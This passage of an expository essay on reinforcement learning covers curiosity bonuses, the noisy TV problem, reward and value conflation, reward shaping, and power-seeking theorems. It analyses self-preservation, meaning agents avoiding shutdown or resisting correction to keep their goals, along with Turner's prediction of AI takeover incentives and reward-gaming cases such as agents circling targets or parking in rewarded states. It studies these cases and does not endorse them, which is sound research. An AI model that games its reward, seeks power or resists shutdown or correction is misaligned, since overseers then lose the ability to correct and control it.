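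A system rewarded for a means often achieves the end too. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained systems in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games, with no task reward, only a reward for errors in predicting what would happen next. One version still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The systems also learned to avoid dying as a means to novelty, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. The researchers suggest that novelty and score go together in these games because game designers lay out new challenges along the way to winning. In an office building, seeking novelty may not help a system complete its task.

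### The noisy TV

A bonus for prediction errors should shrink as the system learns, but it can't shrink if the outcome is random. Suppose the post room has a TV that jumps to one of eight channels at random whenever the robot presses a button. Even a perfect model can only give each channel a probability of 1/8. If the bonus is the surprise, $-\log p$, every press pays $\log 8$, about 2.08, for ever. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, endless pressing is worth

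$$\frac{0.01 \times 2.08}{1-0.99} = 2.08$$

If a delivery earns 1 and ends the episode, the robot does best by never delivering anything.

Burda and colleagues tested this thought experiment, known as the noisy TV problem, in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Without a bonus, the system never found the reward in any trial. With one, it typically learned to reach the reward every time. They then added a TV and an action that changed the channel. The bonus drew the system to the TV and learning slowed drastically, although some runs eventually reached the reward consistently.

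A system can fall into the same trap without a TV. In the paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues also tested a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen of Montezuma's Revenge. The game sometimes repeated the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so a system at the boundary between two rooms could not predict whether its next step would take it across. It kept earning the bonus by going back and forth between the rooms. It scored 400 points on average, compared with 2,497 for a system trained without any bonus.

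Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the earliest was to reward prediction errors only if they fall over time. A random channel never becomes easier to predict, so in the long run it gives no reward. Burda and colleagues object that such measures take too much computation to use at scale. Another approach is to ignore whatever the agent's actions don't affect. This works for a TV across the room but fails if the agent holds the remote control.

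Random network distillation trains a network to predict a fixed function of the current image, so random changes between images do not in themselves make the prediction impossible. But a screen of fresh static is still new to the network. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried a TV through a maze and could switch on new static at any time, and the method's bonus was highest when it did.

How much harm this does depends on the task. Bastankhah and colleagues put a source of noise in one room of a small maze. A system trained with random network distillation spent two to four times as long there as their goal-directed agent, which has no novelty bonus. Yet the noise lowered the distillation system's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent. Methods designed to resist noise can also be slow to do so. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tested one that eventually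 gave no reward for either random or predictable changes, but this took about 400 steps, and in the meantime the method made the random changes more attractive.

### Exploring after the task is solved

A system may also keep collecting the exploration bonus after it has earned all the task reward it has learned to get. In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues saw their agent jump back and forth over a moving skull, step between laser gates and get on and off disappearing bridges. They called this "dancing with skulls". They tentatively suggest that such moments are hard to reach, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and keep looking new. In a game this only wastes time, but the same incentive would give a physical robot a reason to linger near danger.

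Chen, Hong and colleagues show in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* that the bonus can also keep a system from finishing the task. In their small test world, a goal at the top of the map gave the only task reward. Dots appeared in new places along the bottom corridor in every episode, so the corridor always looked new. A system trained with random network distillation did worse than one trained on the task reward alone.

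Their remedy is a constraint. The system may collect as much bonus as it likes, provided that it earns as much task reward as the best policy trained for the task alone:

$$\max_\pi J_{\text{mixed}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ is the expected task return, and $J_{\text{mixed}}$ also counts the bonus. Nobody knows the maximum on the right in advance, so the method, called EIPO, trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its performance as an estimate. The mixed policy maximises $(1+\alpha)r + b$. During training, EIPO raises $\alpha$, reducing the bonus's relative weight, when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, and lowers $\alpha$ when it earns more.

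Chen and colleagues compared this with simpler remedies on 61 Atari games. One gradually reduces the bonus during training. Another trains separate policies for exploring and exploiting and keeps them similar, but without the constraint. The middle column gives the probability that a method beats training on the task reward alone. The last column gives scores scaled relative to task-only training, only for games where the ordinary bonus helps.

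| Method | Probability of beating task-only training | Mean scaled score where the bonus helps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | 0.49 | 385 |
| Bonus reduced over time | 0.57 | 384 |
| Separate policies | 0.51 | 1.5 |
| EIPO | 0.65 | 436 |

Across all the games, a fixed bonus was no better than none. It helped greatly in a few games and did harm in others, such as James Bond. Reducing the bonus over time made an improvement more likely and lost little in the games that needed it. But the designer has to choose the schedule before knowing when the system will find the reward, and in some games, such as Carnival, EIPO increased the bonus's influence near the end of training. Using separate policies lost nearly all the bonus's benefit in the hard games, although the First-Explore and DREAM results described earlier show that other versions of this idea can work well. Training two policies also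 takes a lot more data if each has to collect its own.

EIPO's advantage in the last column is uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from 109 to 875. Chen and colleagues also found its gains less consistent when they used a different bonus. And the constraint can't help a system that hasn't found any task reward, because if both policies earn 0, the mixed one satisfies the constraint even while it watches TV.

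### When a stepping stone earns reward

Besides novelty, designers may reward other means, such as progress in the form of reaching the corridor outside the recipient's office. Marklund and colleagues found that even a slight confusion of means and ends, where the reward for the means is small, can produce the worst possible behaviour.

They measure performance by the average reward per step, $r_\pi$, and write $r_*$ for the best achievable average. The value of a state is then how much more than this average the agent can expect to collect from there:

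$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\,(r(S_t) - r_*) \;\Big|\; S_0 = s\Big]$$

where the agent follows the best policy. As before, reward represents terminal goals and value includes what a state leads to. A proxy reward $\hat r$, the one that training actually uses, conflates the two if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $c > 0$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, excluding 0. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 1$ the proxy is pure value. The constants $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

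Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the parcel robot version, the robot waits in the post room until a parcel arrives, carries it to the corridor for a reward of $-1$, then delivers it for a reward of $M$.

| State | True reward | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post room (common state) | 0 | Corridor with probability $\varepsilon$, otherwise post room | Post room |
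| Corridor (instrumental goal) | −1 | Delivery | Corridor |
| Delivery (terminal goal) | $M$ | Post room | Post room |

Let $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/50$. A robot that always moves spends 50 steps on average in the post room, one in the corridor and one delivering. It earns 19 every 52 steps, so

$$r_* = \frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon} = \frac{19}{52} \approx 0.365$$

A robot that stays in the post room averages 0, and one that parks in the corridor averages −1, the lowest of any policy.

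From delivery, the robot collects 20 and returns to the post room, so $V_*(\text{delivery}) - V_*(\text{post room}) = 20 - 0.365 = 19.63$. From the corridor, it loses 1 and moves to delivery, so the corridor's value is 1.365 below that of delivery. If we set the post room's value to 0, delivery is worth 19.63 and the corridor 18.27. In the post room, each step has a 1/50 chance of gaining 18.27, which balances the average of 0.365 that the calculation subtracts.

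The corridor therefore has the lowest reward of the three states but almost the highest value. With $c = 1$ and $k = 0$, its proxy reward is $-(1-\beta) + 18.27\beta$, which rises steeply with $\beta$.

| Degree of conflation $\beta$ | Proxy average from delivering | Proxy average from parking in the corridor | True average of the policy that training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.365 | −1 | 0.365 |
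| 0.05 | 0.384 | −0.04 | 0.365 |
| 0.10 | 0.402 | 0.93 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 18.27 | −1 |

At $\beta \approx 0.072$, the best policy under the proxy reward switches from making deliveries to parking in the corridor. At that point, a step in the corridor gives the robot a proxy reward of only 0.39, compared with almost 20 for a delivery. But the robot can collect the 0.39 at every step and the 20 only about once in 52 steps. More training on the proxy does not help, because parking maximizes it.

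Theorem 1 generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation $\beta_*$, however small, every policy that is best for the proxy has a true average reward of −1 if $M is large enough and $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Marklund and colleagues prove this for $\varepsilon < \beta_*/3$ and $M > 9/\beta_*^2$. For $\beta_* = 0.1$, these bounds require $\varepsilon$ below 1/30 and $M$ above 900, although the calculation above shows that the failure already happens with $M = 20$. The switching point is roughly $1/M + \varepsilon$, so less conflation is enough to cause the failure when the prize is bigger and rarer.

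"Slight" here describes the weight $\beta$, not necessarily the change in the reward. A weight of 0.072 is enough because it multiplies a value of 18.27. The example also requires that the agent can reach the real prize only rarely but can occupy a valuable, unrewarding state as often as it likes. If the robot had to leave the corridor after one step, it could not park there.

### How a system can learn the wrong reward from people

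Designers need not write the confusion into the reward themselves. Many systems learn a reward function from people, who watch two short clips of behaviour and pick the one they prefer. The standard method assumes that a person prefers clip $h$ to clip $h'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\hat R(h) - \hat R(h')\big)$$

where $\hat R$ is the total estimated reward within a clip and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. It then picks the rewards that best explain the choices. But people also care about where a clip is heading. Someone who sees the robot arrive in the corridor with a parcel will probably prefer this to a clip of it waiting in the post room, even though neither clip shows a delivery.

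Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the last state to each clip's total. If both clips show a single move from the same starting point, the starting rewards cancel and the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The standard method counts that difference as reward. By Theorem 2, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation ($\beta = 1$).

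In the three-state example, Theorem 3 shows that the robot then parks in the corridor whenever

$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1/50$, any prize above 1.021 is enough. Longer clips contain more of the true reward, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value.

Marklund and colleagues point to a similar result in a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents played Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch the suspect.

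Handwritten rewards have had the same effect. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. In a 1998 experiment, an agent that earned reward for steering a bicycle closer to a goal learned to circle the goal. These cases fit the explanation well, but they don't test the theorem, which covers only the three-state example. The researchers expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real learned rewards.

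They also describe how the mechanism could make an AI system resist shutdown, even if it did not need to stay on for any other goal. Suppose that people want the system to shut down, and the learned reward function gives it reward for steps towards doing so. The system could then get more reward by repeating those steps indefinitely than by shutting down.

One remedy is to change what the method assumes about people. Van Roy describes a model that separately learns, from people's choices, a reward for what happens in a clip and a value for where it ends. This addresses the cause directly, though Marklund and colleagues warn that separating reward from value perfectly may be too difficult, and that even a small remaining error can be enough to cause the same problem.

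### Paying for progress without changing the goal

A designer who wants to reward progress can do so without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the method, potential-based shaping, in 1999. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses when it goes back.

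The proof is short. Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)\big] = -\Phi(S_0)$$

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the one at the start. (This assumes that the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1.) The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. The best policy therefore remains the best.

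The same cancellation works for average reward, with $\gamma = 1$. Suppose the post room has a potential of 0, the corridor 18 and delivery 20. The robot gains 18 on entering the corridor, gains 2 on delivering and loses 20 on returning to the post room, so a full round adds nothing. Parking in the corridor also adds nothing, because the potential doesn't change. The robot gets an early signal that the corridor is useful, but parking there still averages −1.

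Potential-based shaping is also unusually robust to a sign flip. If an error reverses only the shaping term, the result is still potential-based shaping, with $-\Phi$ in place of $\Phi$. The reversed hints may slow learning, but they don't change the best policy.

To use this method, the designer needs to know roughly which states represent progress, and badly chosen potentials can mislead a system that learns from limited experience. If episodes can end, all the final states need the same potential, usually 0, or the agent may gain by ending in the wrong place. An ordinary novelty bonus doesn't fit the formula. An agent that travels around a loop of unfamiliar rooms earns a bonus for every room, while the rewards from any potential based on location alone add up to zero around the loop when $\gamma = 1$. To get the guarantee, the designer would have to include the record of past visits in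 the state.

Small errors can also matter when the reward is an action's optimal advantage. This is the expected return from taking the action and acting optimally afterwards, minus the state's optimal value, $V_*$. It equals the expected true reward plus shaping with $\Phi = V_*$, so using it as a reward preserves the best policy. But Marklund and colleagues report that when W. Bradley Knox and colleagues trained agents in 2024 on learned approximations of the advantage, the agents did poorly in several tasks.

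### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but this guarantee is useful only if the agent can find that policy. An agent with little time, memory or foresight may achieve its designer's goal more fully if its reward differs from that goal.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) made this idea precise by separating reward from fitness. Fitness measures how well the agent did over its life by the designer's or evolution's standard. The optimal reward function is the one that gives a particular agent, learning in a particular range of environments, the highest expected fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness measure.

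In their experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one point of fitness for every step it was not hungry. Water gave no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst.

Many of these rewards beat the best reward based on fitness alone, and all those that did penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04. Rewarding a means therefore worked better than rewarding only the end, but the size of the penalty mattered a lot. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time but led to less eating. This resembles the example of the robot in the corridor, with drinking in place of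 parking.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) found a similar benefit from rewarding exploration. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see the worm only when it reached it, and did not remember which corridors it had checked. The researchers added a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently in its current location, and searched for the best reward weights.

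| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions not taken recently | 0.0745 |
| Planner that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 |

The bird that earned reward only for eating ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. When it also earned reward for trying neglected actions, it ate one about every 13 steps, although the best weights were 0.989 for trying those actions and only 0.147 for eating. The extra reward did not trap the bird, because repeating an action made that action less attractive and the search kept taking the bird past places where worms appeared.

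In a related test, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate planning depths, but not once the bird could plan eight steps, which was enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. This agrees with the earlier result that a perfect planner explores without a bonus. The conjecture also suggests that a bonus suited to a weak system may become a liability as the system improves.

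### Curiosity as an evolved goal

This reasoning supports the earlier suggestion that human curiosity began as a means and became an end. Singh and colleagues also consider this likely. A young animal can't calculate what knowledge will be worth years later, so a built-in reward for learning could make up for its limited foresight.

The behaviour of people and animals fits this proposal. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues cite experiments in which people risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick, and monkeys gave up juice for information about future rewards. We would expect such choices if information had become a terminal goal, but they don't show how it became one. A habit learned because information had often been useful could produce the same choices. But Singh and colleagues reply that much psychological evidence shows intrinsically motivated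 behaviour arising in animals that have never experienced it paired with food or other biological needs.

The most useful kind of curiosity to evolve depends on the environment. Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents that sought one of six rewards, including novelty, surprise and information gain (how much an observation changes the agent's model of the world). Agents that sought surprise tended to stay in rooms with random outcomes even after they had learned enough about them, much like an agent watching a noisy TV. A mixture of novelty and information gain performed close to the best across the environments tested. Natural selection could therefore have favoured a form of curiosity that largely avoids this problem, though a simulation can't show that it did.

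### How a means becomes attractive through learning

A means can also become attractive without a built-in reward of its own. Singh and colleagues compare learned value to secondary reward in psychology. Once an animal or program learns that something predicts reward, that thing can itself reinforce behaviour. The parcel robot moves to the corridor because it estimates the corridor's value as high, without needing to work out each time that a delivery will follow. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes goes further and argues that a single store of value holds both instrumental and terminal goals, a claim that a later section examines.

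Unlike a built-in reward, a learned value should fade when it stops predicting reward. In Q-learning, which the agents used, each try moves an action's estimated value towards a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of what follows. The learning rate $\eta$ is the fraction of the gap closed on each try. If the action no longer brings any reward and leads nowhere of value, the target is zero, and each try multiplies the estimate by $1-\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the estimate halves after 7 tries and falls below 1% of its original size after 44. With $\eta = 0.01$, it halves after 69 tries and falls below 1% after 459.

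Value estimates for earlier steps fade more slowly because they depend on later estimates that are also out of date. Suppose deliveries stop earning reward but the robot keeps making the same trip, with $\eta = 0.1$. The estimate for the delivery halves after 7 trips, and the estimate for the move just before it halves after 17. Exploration often comes many steps before the reward, so its estimated value could outlast that of the final step.

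A false estimate can also persist for a while because it is updated from itself. Suppose the office is now locked, and staying put has become the action with the highest estimate in the corridor. The robot stays, gets no reward, and updates that estimate using the value of the corridor, which is the same estimate. Each step therefore multiplies the estimate by $1-\eta(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate takes 693 steps to halve. During that time, the robot behaves much as if being in the corridor were a terminal goal.

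These figures apply to a table with a separate entry for each action, where an estimate changes only when the agent tries that action. If the robot abandons the corridor for something better, the corridor's remaining value does not change and may lead the robot back if the alternative disappears. In a neural network, training on one situation changes the estimates for others, so the value may fade faster or slower.

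If learning stops, the estimate doesn't fade at all. *Reward Function Design*, an online guide, points out that some systems judge their plans by a learned value function instead of the true reward, and that the two will differ in situations unlike those in training. Such a system could keep seeking a means that no longer leads to anything, even if its designers never rewarded that means directly.

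## What an agent and its exact opposite both want

Suppose a maximiser and a minimiser have the same beliefs and planning skill. The maximiser seeks the highest expected utility $u$ and the minimiser seeks the lowest, which is the same as maximising expected $-u$. Each works out its plan from scratch, so neither has habits left over from training. Good's theorem holds for any utilities, so free information can't make either agent worse off by its own standard. How much each gains depends on its options.

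### Two options

In the penicillin example, a free allergy test raised the sister's chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.93. Without the test, an agent with reversed utilities would withhold penicillin, leaving her a 0.30 chance. With the test, it would give her penicillin only if she was allergic, lowering her chance to 0.27. The test is worth 0.03 to both agents, although they use it in opposite ways.

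The two values are always equal when the agent makes one choice between two options. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the expected utilities of the options after the agent has seen the result. Before it looks, their averages are $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$. The value of the information to each agent is

$$I(u) = \mathbb{E}[\max(X,Y)] - \max(\bar X,\bar Y), \qquad I(-u) = \min(\bar X,\bar Y) - \mathbb{E}[\min(X,Y)]$$

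The larger of two numbers plus the smaller is just their sum, so

$$I(u) - I(-u) = \mathbb{E}[X+Y] - (\bar X + \bar Y) = 0$$

The gambling machine gives the same result. Its known arm pays with probability 0.6. The agent's estimate for the unknown arm starts at 0.5, then moves to 2/3 after a win or 1/3 after a loss. Each cell shows the arm the agent would choose and that arm's chance of paying.

| | Without a test | After a win | After a loss | Average after a test | Gain per later pull |
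|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Known, 0.6 | Unknown, 0.667 | Known, 0.6 | 0.633 | 0.033 |
| Minimiser | Unknown, 0.5 | Known, 0.6 | Unknown, 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.033 |

The maximiser gives up 0.1 on the first pull to test the unknown arm, which is why it needed more than four pulls to come out ahead. The minimiser gives up nothing, because the unknown arm already looks better to it. It tries that arm at once, even if it has only one pull and can never use the result. The information is worth exactly as much as before the payoffs were reversed, though an observer might conclude that the reversal had made the agent more curious.

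### Three options

Suppose there is also a third arm with a known reward probability of 0.1. The maximiser ignores it, so one test of the unknown arm is still worth 0.033 per later pull. The test is worth nothing to the minimiser, which would pull the third arm whatever the result, because the unknown arm's estimated reward probability would be either 1/3 or 2/3, both above 0.1.

A longer series of tests could still lead the minimiser to prefer the unknown arm. After nine losses in a row, its estimate for that arm would be 1/11, just below 0.1. But even if one pull revealed the arm's exact probability, the minimiser would gain only 0.005 per later pull on average, compared with 0.08 for the maximiser. It would give up 0.4 on that first pull, so it would need more than 80 later pulls to more than make up for that.

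The equality fails because information helps only if it can change a choice. The maximiser needs to know which option is best, and the minimiser needs to know which is worst. With two options, finding the best also identifies the worst, but with three it may not. Reversing the reward can also make exploring more valuable. If the third arm gave a reward with probability 0.95 instead, the test would be worth nothing to the maximiser and 0.033 to the minimiser.

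An agent can therefore still tend to explore after its reward is flipped, but what it explores, and how much, may change completely. An agent that makes a long series of decisions has many possible plans, so we should expect the two values to differ in most realistic tasks.

### Keeping options open

Information is one of several things that might be useful for almost any goal. Another is the ability to do many different things later. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a state $s$ as

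$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from a range of possible ones, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the value of $s$ to an agent that follows the best policy for $R$. The formula subtracts the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighboring state and remain there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

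Turner and colleagues prove that if one action gives an agent all the options of another (after relabelling states) and more, then the first action is optimal for "most" reward functions. This requires that the two actions be the only ways to reach the states they lead to. The researchers also prove that, for any single state where an agent could stay forever, most reward functions lead an agent that maximises average reward to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is usually such a state, with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it.

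"Most" has an unusual meaning in these theorems. Rearranging the rewards among the states gives different versions of a reward function. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its versions favour that action as favour the alternative. The proof shows that swapping some of the rewards turns each version that favours the action with fewer options into one that favours the action with more, and that no two versions turn into the same one.

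### Agents that choose the worst outcome

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the agent need not be optimal. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose each setting that leads to set $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that lead to set $B$, and no two settings share a rearrangement. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$. This result doesn't cover a procedure that always picks an outcome from $A$, whatever its settings.

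Turner and Tadepalli's list of decision rules includes choosing the worst outcome, which they call anti-rational choice. It also includes choosing any outcome that is good enough, and favouring better outcomes without always choosing the best. They note that minimising $u$ is equivalent to maximising $-u$. The theorem for maximisers covers every utility function, including $-u$, so it already implies the result for minimisers.

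They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: the player dies, gets a cherry or gets an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

| Utility of dying | Number of assignments | Maximiser | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Dies | Survives |
| 5 | 2 | Survives | Survives |
| 0 | 2 | Survives | Dies |

Each agent survives in four of the six cases, but both survive in only two. The overlap grows with the number of outcomes. If there are 100 outcomes with different utilities, both agents avoid dying unless it is the best or worst outcome, so both survive in 98% of the assignments.

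### Why "most" does not settle a particular pair

The 98% figure assumes that dying is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking and that no two outcomes are equally good. Real reward functions often give nearly every state the same reward. Suppose an agent can end up in any of 100 final states, one of which is shutdown, and only one state has a nonzero reward. The table counts the 100 versions of each reward function, one for each state that could have the nonzero reward.

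| Reward for the special state | Versions that favour staying on | Versions that favour shutdown | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 99 |

The theorem is true in both rows, but in the second, an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown only in the one version where shutdown is the penalized state. In the other 99 versions, shutdown is as good as any other option.

With a reward of 1 for each delivery, the parcel robot has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't deliver anything once it is off. With a reward of −1 for each delivery, it can do no better than 0, which shutdown guarantees, so it would accept shutdown but have no reason to seek it.

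Small details of the reward can change this. If the designers had also subtracted 0.01 per step to make the robot hurry, the reversed robot would receive 0.01 for every step it stayed on, so it would avoid shutdown without ever delivering a parcel. If they had instead added 0.01 per step for staying in service, the reversed robot would want to shut down at once.

The original agent can also be the one that prefers shutdown. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that can shut down or enter one of two rooms. It values shutdown at 3, settling anywhere in the left room at 2, and settling anywhere in the right room at 1, so it shuts itself down. Its opposite values these outcomes at −3, −2 and −1, so it would go to the right room.

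Turner and Tadepalli's discussion of Montezuma's Revenge has a similar gap. They consider rewards that add a fixed amount for each item the player holds at the end. DQN, an older algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whichever of these rewards it is given. A better explorer can learn to fetch either a key from the first room or a sword from further away. If it stays for the key, swapping the rewards for the two items makes it fetch the sword instead. They therefore expect algorithms that explore better to be easier to retarget, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

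But the argument assumes that every item has a positive reward. If all the rewards become negative, the player does best by finishing with nothing, which it can do without leaving the first room. Swapping the rewards for the key and the sword still gives it no reason to leave. A result about rearranging rewards therefore need not hold when their signs are reversed.

### Resources

Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which give distant rewards almost full weight will tend to gather resources, at the expense of any other agents around them, but the theorems do not show this. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner goes further and predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

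An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources directly. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes their toy universe as having several regions filled with bits. An agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into a useless X, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its utility is the number of 1s in each region multiplied by that region's weight.

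Suppose one region has a weight of 3 and another a weight of 0. The maximiser destroys the 1s in the region with a weight of 0 and uses the energy this releases to make 1s in the other. The minimiser destroys the 1s in the region with a weight of 3, which also releases energy. But energy can only make more 1s, so the minimiser has no use for it and no reason to touch the other region. If some regions had negative weights, the minimiser would want 1s there, so it would need energy too.

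In this model, a resource is useful to both agents only if it can move the world in opposite directions. Money and computing power probably can, since people use them both to build and to destroy. But an agent whose reversed goal amounts to doing nothing needs neither resource.

### What the theorems leave unproved

Thorstad mainly objects to the step from these theorems to a catastrophe. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI systems would disempower humanity, someone would have to show that the systems would want power strongly enough to accept that result. An agent that is powerful in Turner and colleagues' sense might use its power to help people. The theorems are even compatible with an agent that shuts itself down because it thinks that is best.

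He also questions the practice of counting states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, then we can't infer much about shutdown from the number of states either. The parcel robot supports this reply, because it earns nothing in any state without a delivery, whether shutdown consists of one such state or a thousand.

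Thorstad's third objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doubts that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more bad rearrangements without making him more likely to have any of them.

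Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They acknowledge that some versions of a reward function may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to choose a good one, but add that one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different goals into a capable agent, so changing the reward could redirect the agent towards outcomes that require power.

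Thorstad seems right that counting rearrangements can't show how likely an AI system is to be dangerous. But his third objection is less reassuring about a reversed reward. Careful design may make a random rearrangement of values very unlikely, yet a single misplaced minus sign can turn $u$ into $-u$.

### Whether either agent would keep its goal

According to many accounts of instrumental convergence, agents will also try to preserve their present goals. Suppose the parcel robot can deliver 100 parcels for a reward of 1 each or break 100 windows for −2 each. Someone offers to reverse the sign of its rewards. If it refuses, it will deliver the parcels and earn 100. If it accepts, it will break the windows, which scores −200 under its present rewards, so it should refuse.

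The reversed robot has the same kind of reason to resist a correction. It earns 200 by breaking windows, and it would count the deliveries it made after a correction as −100. If there are no windows and only deliveries matter, it gets 0 from shutdown and −100 from a correction, so it would let its designers turn it off but would object to being corrected.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals in this way. The argument concerns means-rationality, which requires taking suitable means to one's ends, whether or not those ends are reasonable. Abandoning a goal doesn't violate this requirement, because the agent hasn't yet failed to achieve the goal while it still has it, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own. If the argument is right, neither robot would be irrational to let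 someone change its reward.

The natural reply is that the robot makes its decision while it still wants parcels delivered, and can foresee that accepting the reversal will prevent this. Keeping the goal is then a means to achieving it, like keeping its battery charged. Whether this reply works depends on how the agent evaluates the future. It could add up later results by its present utility function or by whichever one it will have at the time:

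$$\sum_t u_{\text{now}}(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t u_t(s_t)$$

The original robot rates the reversal at −200 using its present utility function. If it uses its future one, it rates the reversal at 200, because it will then want broken windows, and so it accepts. An agent that judges changes by its future utility function would take on whatever goal was easiest to satisfy. In the building without windows, the reversed version of this agent would welcome a correction, because it would go from earning 0 to 100.

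The expected-utility agents in this section are of the first kind, because $u$ stays fixed while they compare plans. For them, the case for preserving goals seems sound. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, likewise finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires is biased towards preserving them and towards leaving less of the future to chance. But Southan and colleagues are right that the case for preserving goals depends on an assumption about the agent, and designers might be able to build an agent that evaluates changes to its goals differently.

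## The sign error in OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 training

Unlike the planning agents of the previous section, a language model changes only through further training. In 2019 OpenAI accidentally trained GPT-2 on a reward with the wrong sign. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the accident in a single paragraph.

### The training set-up

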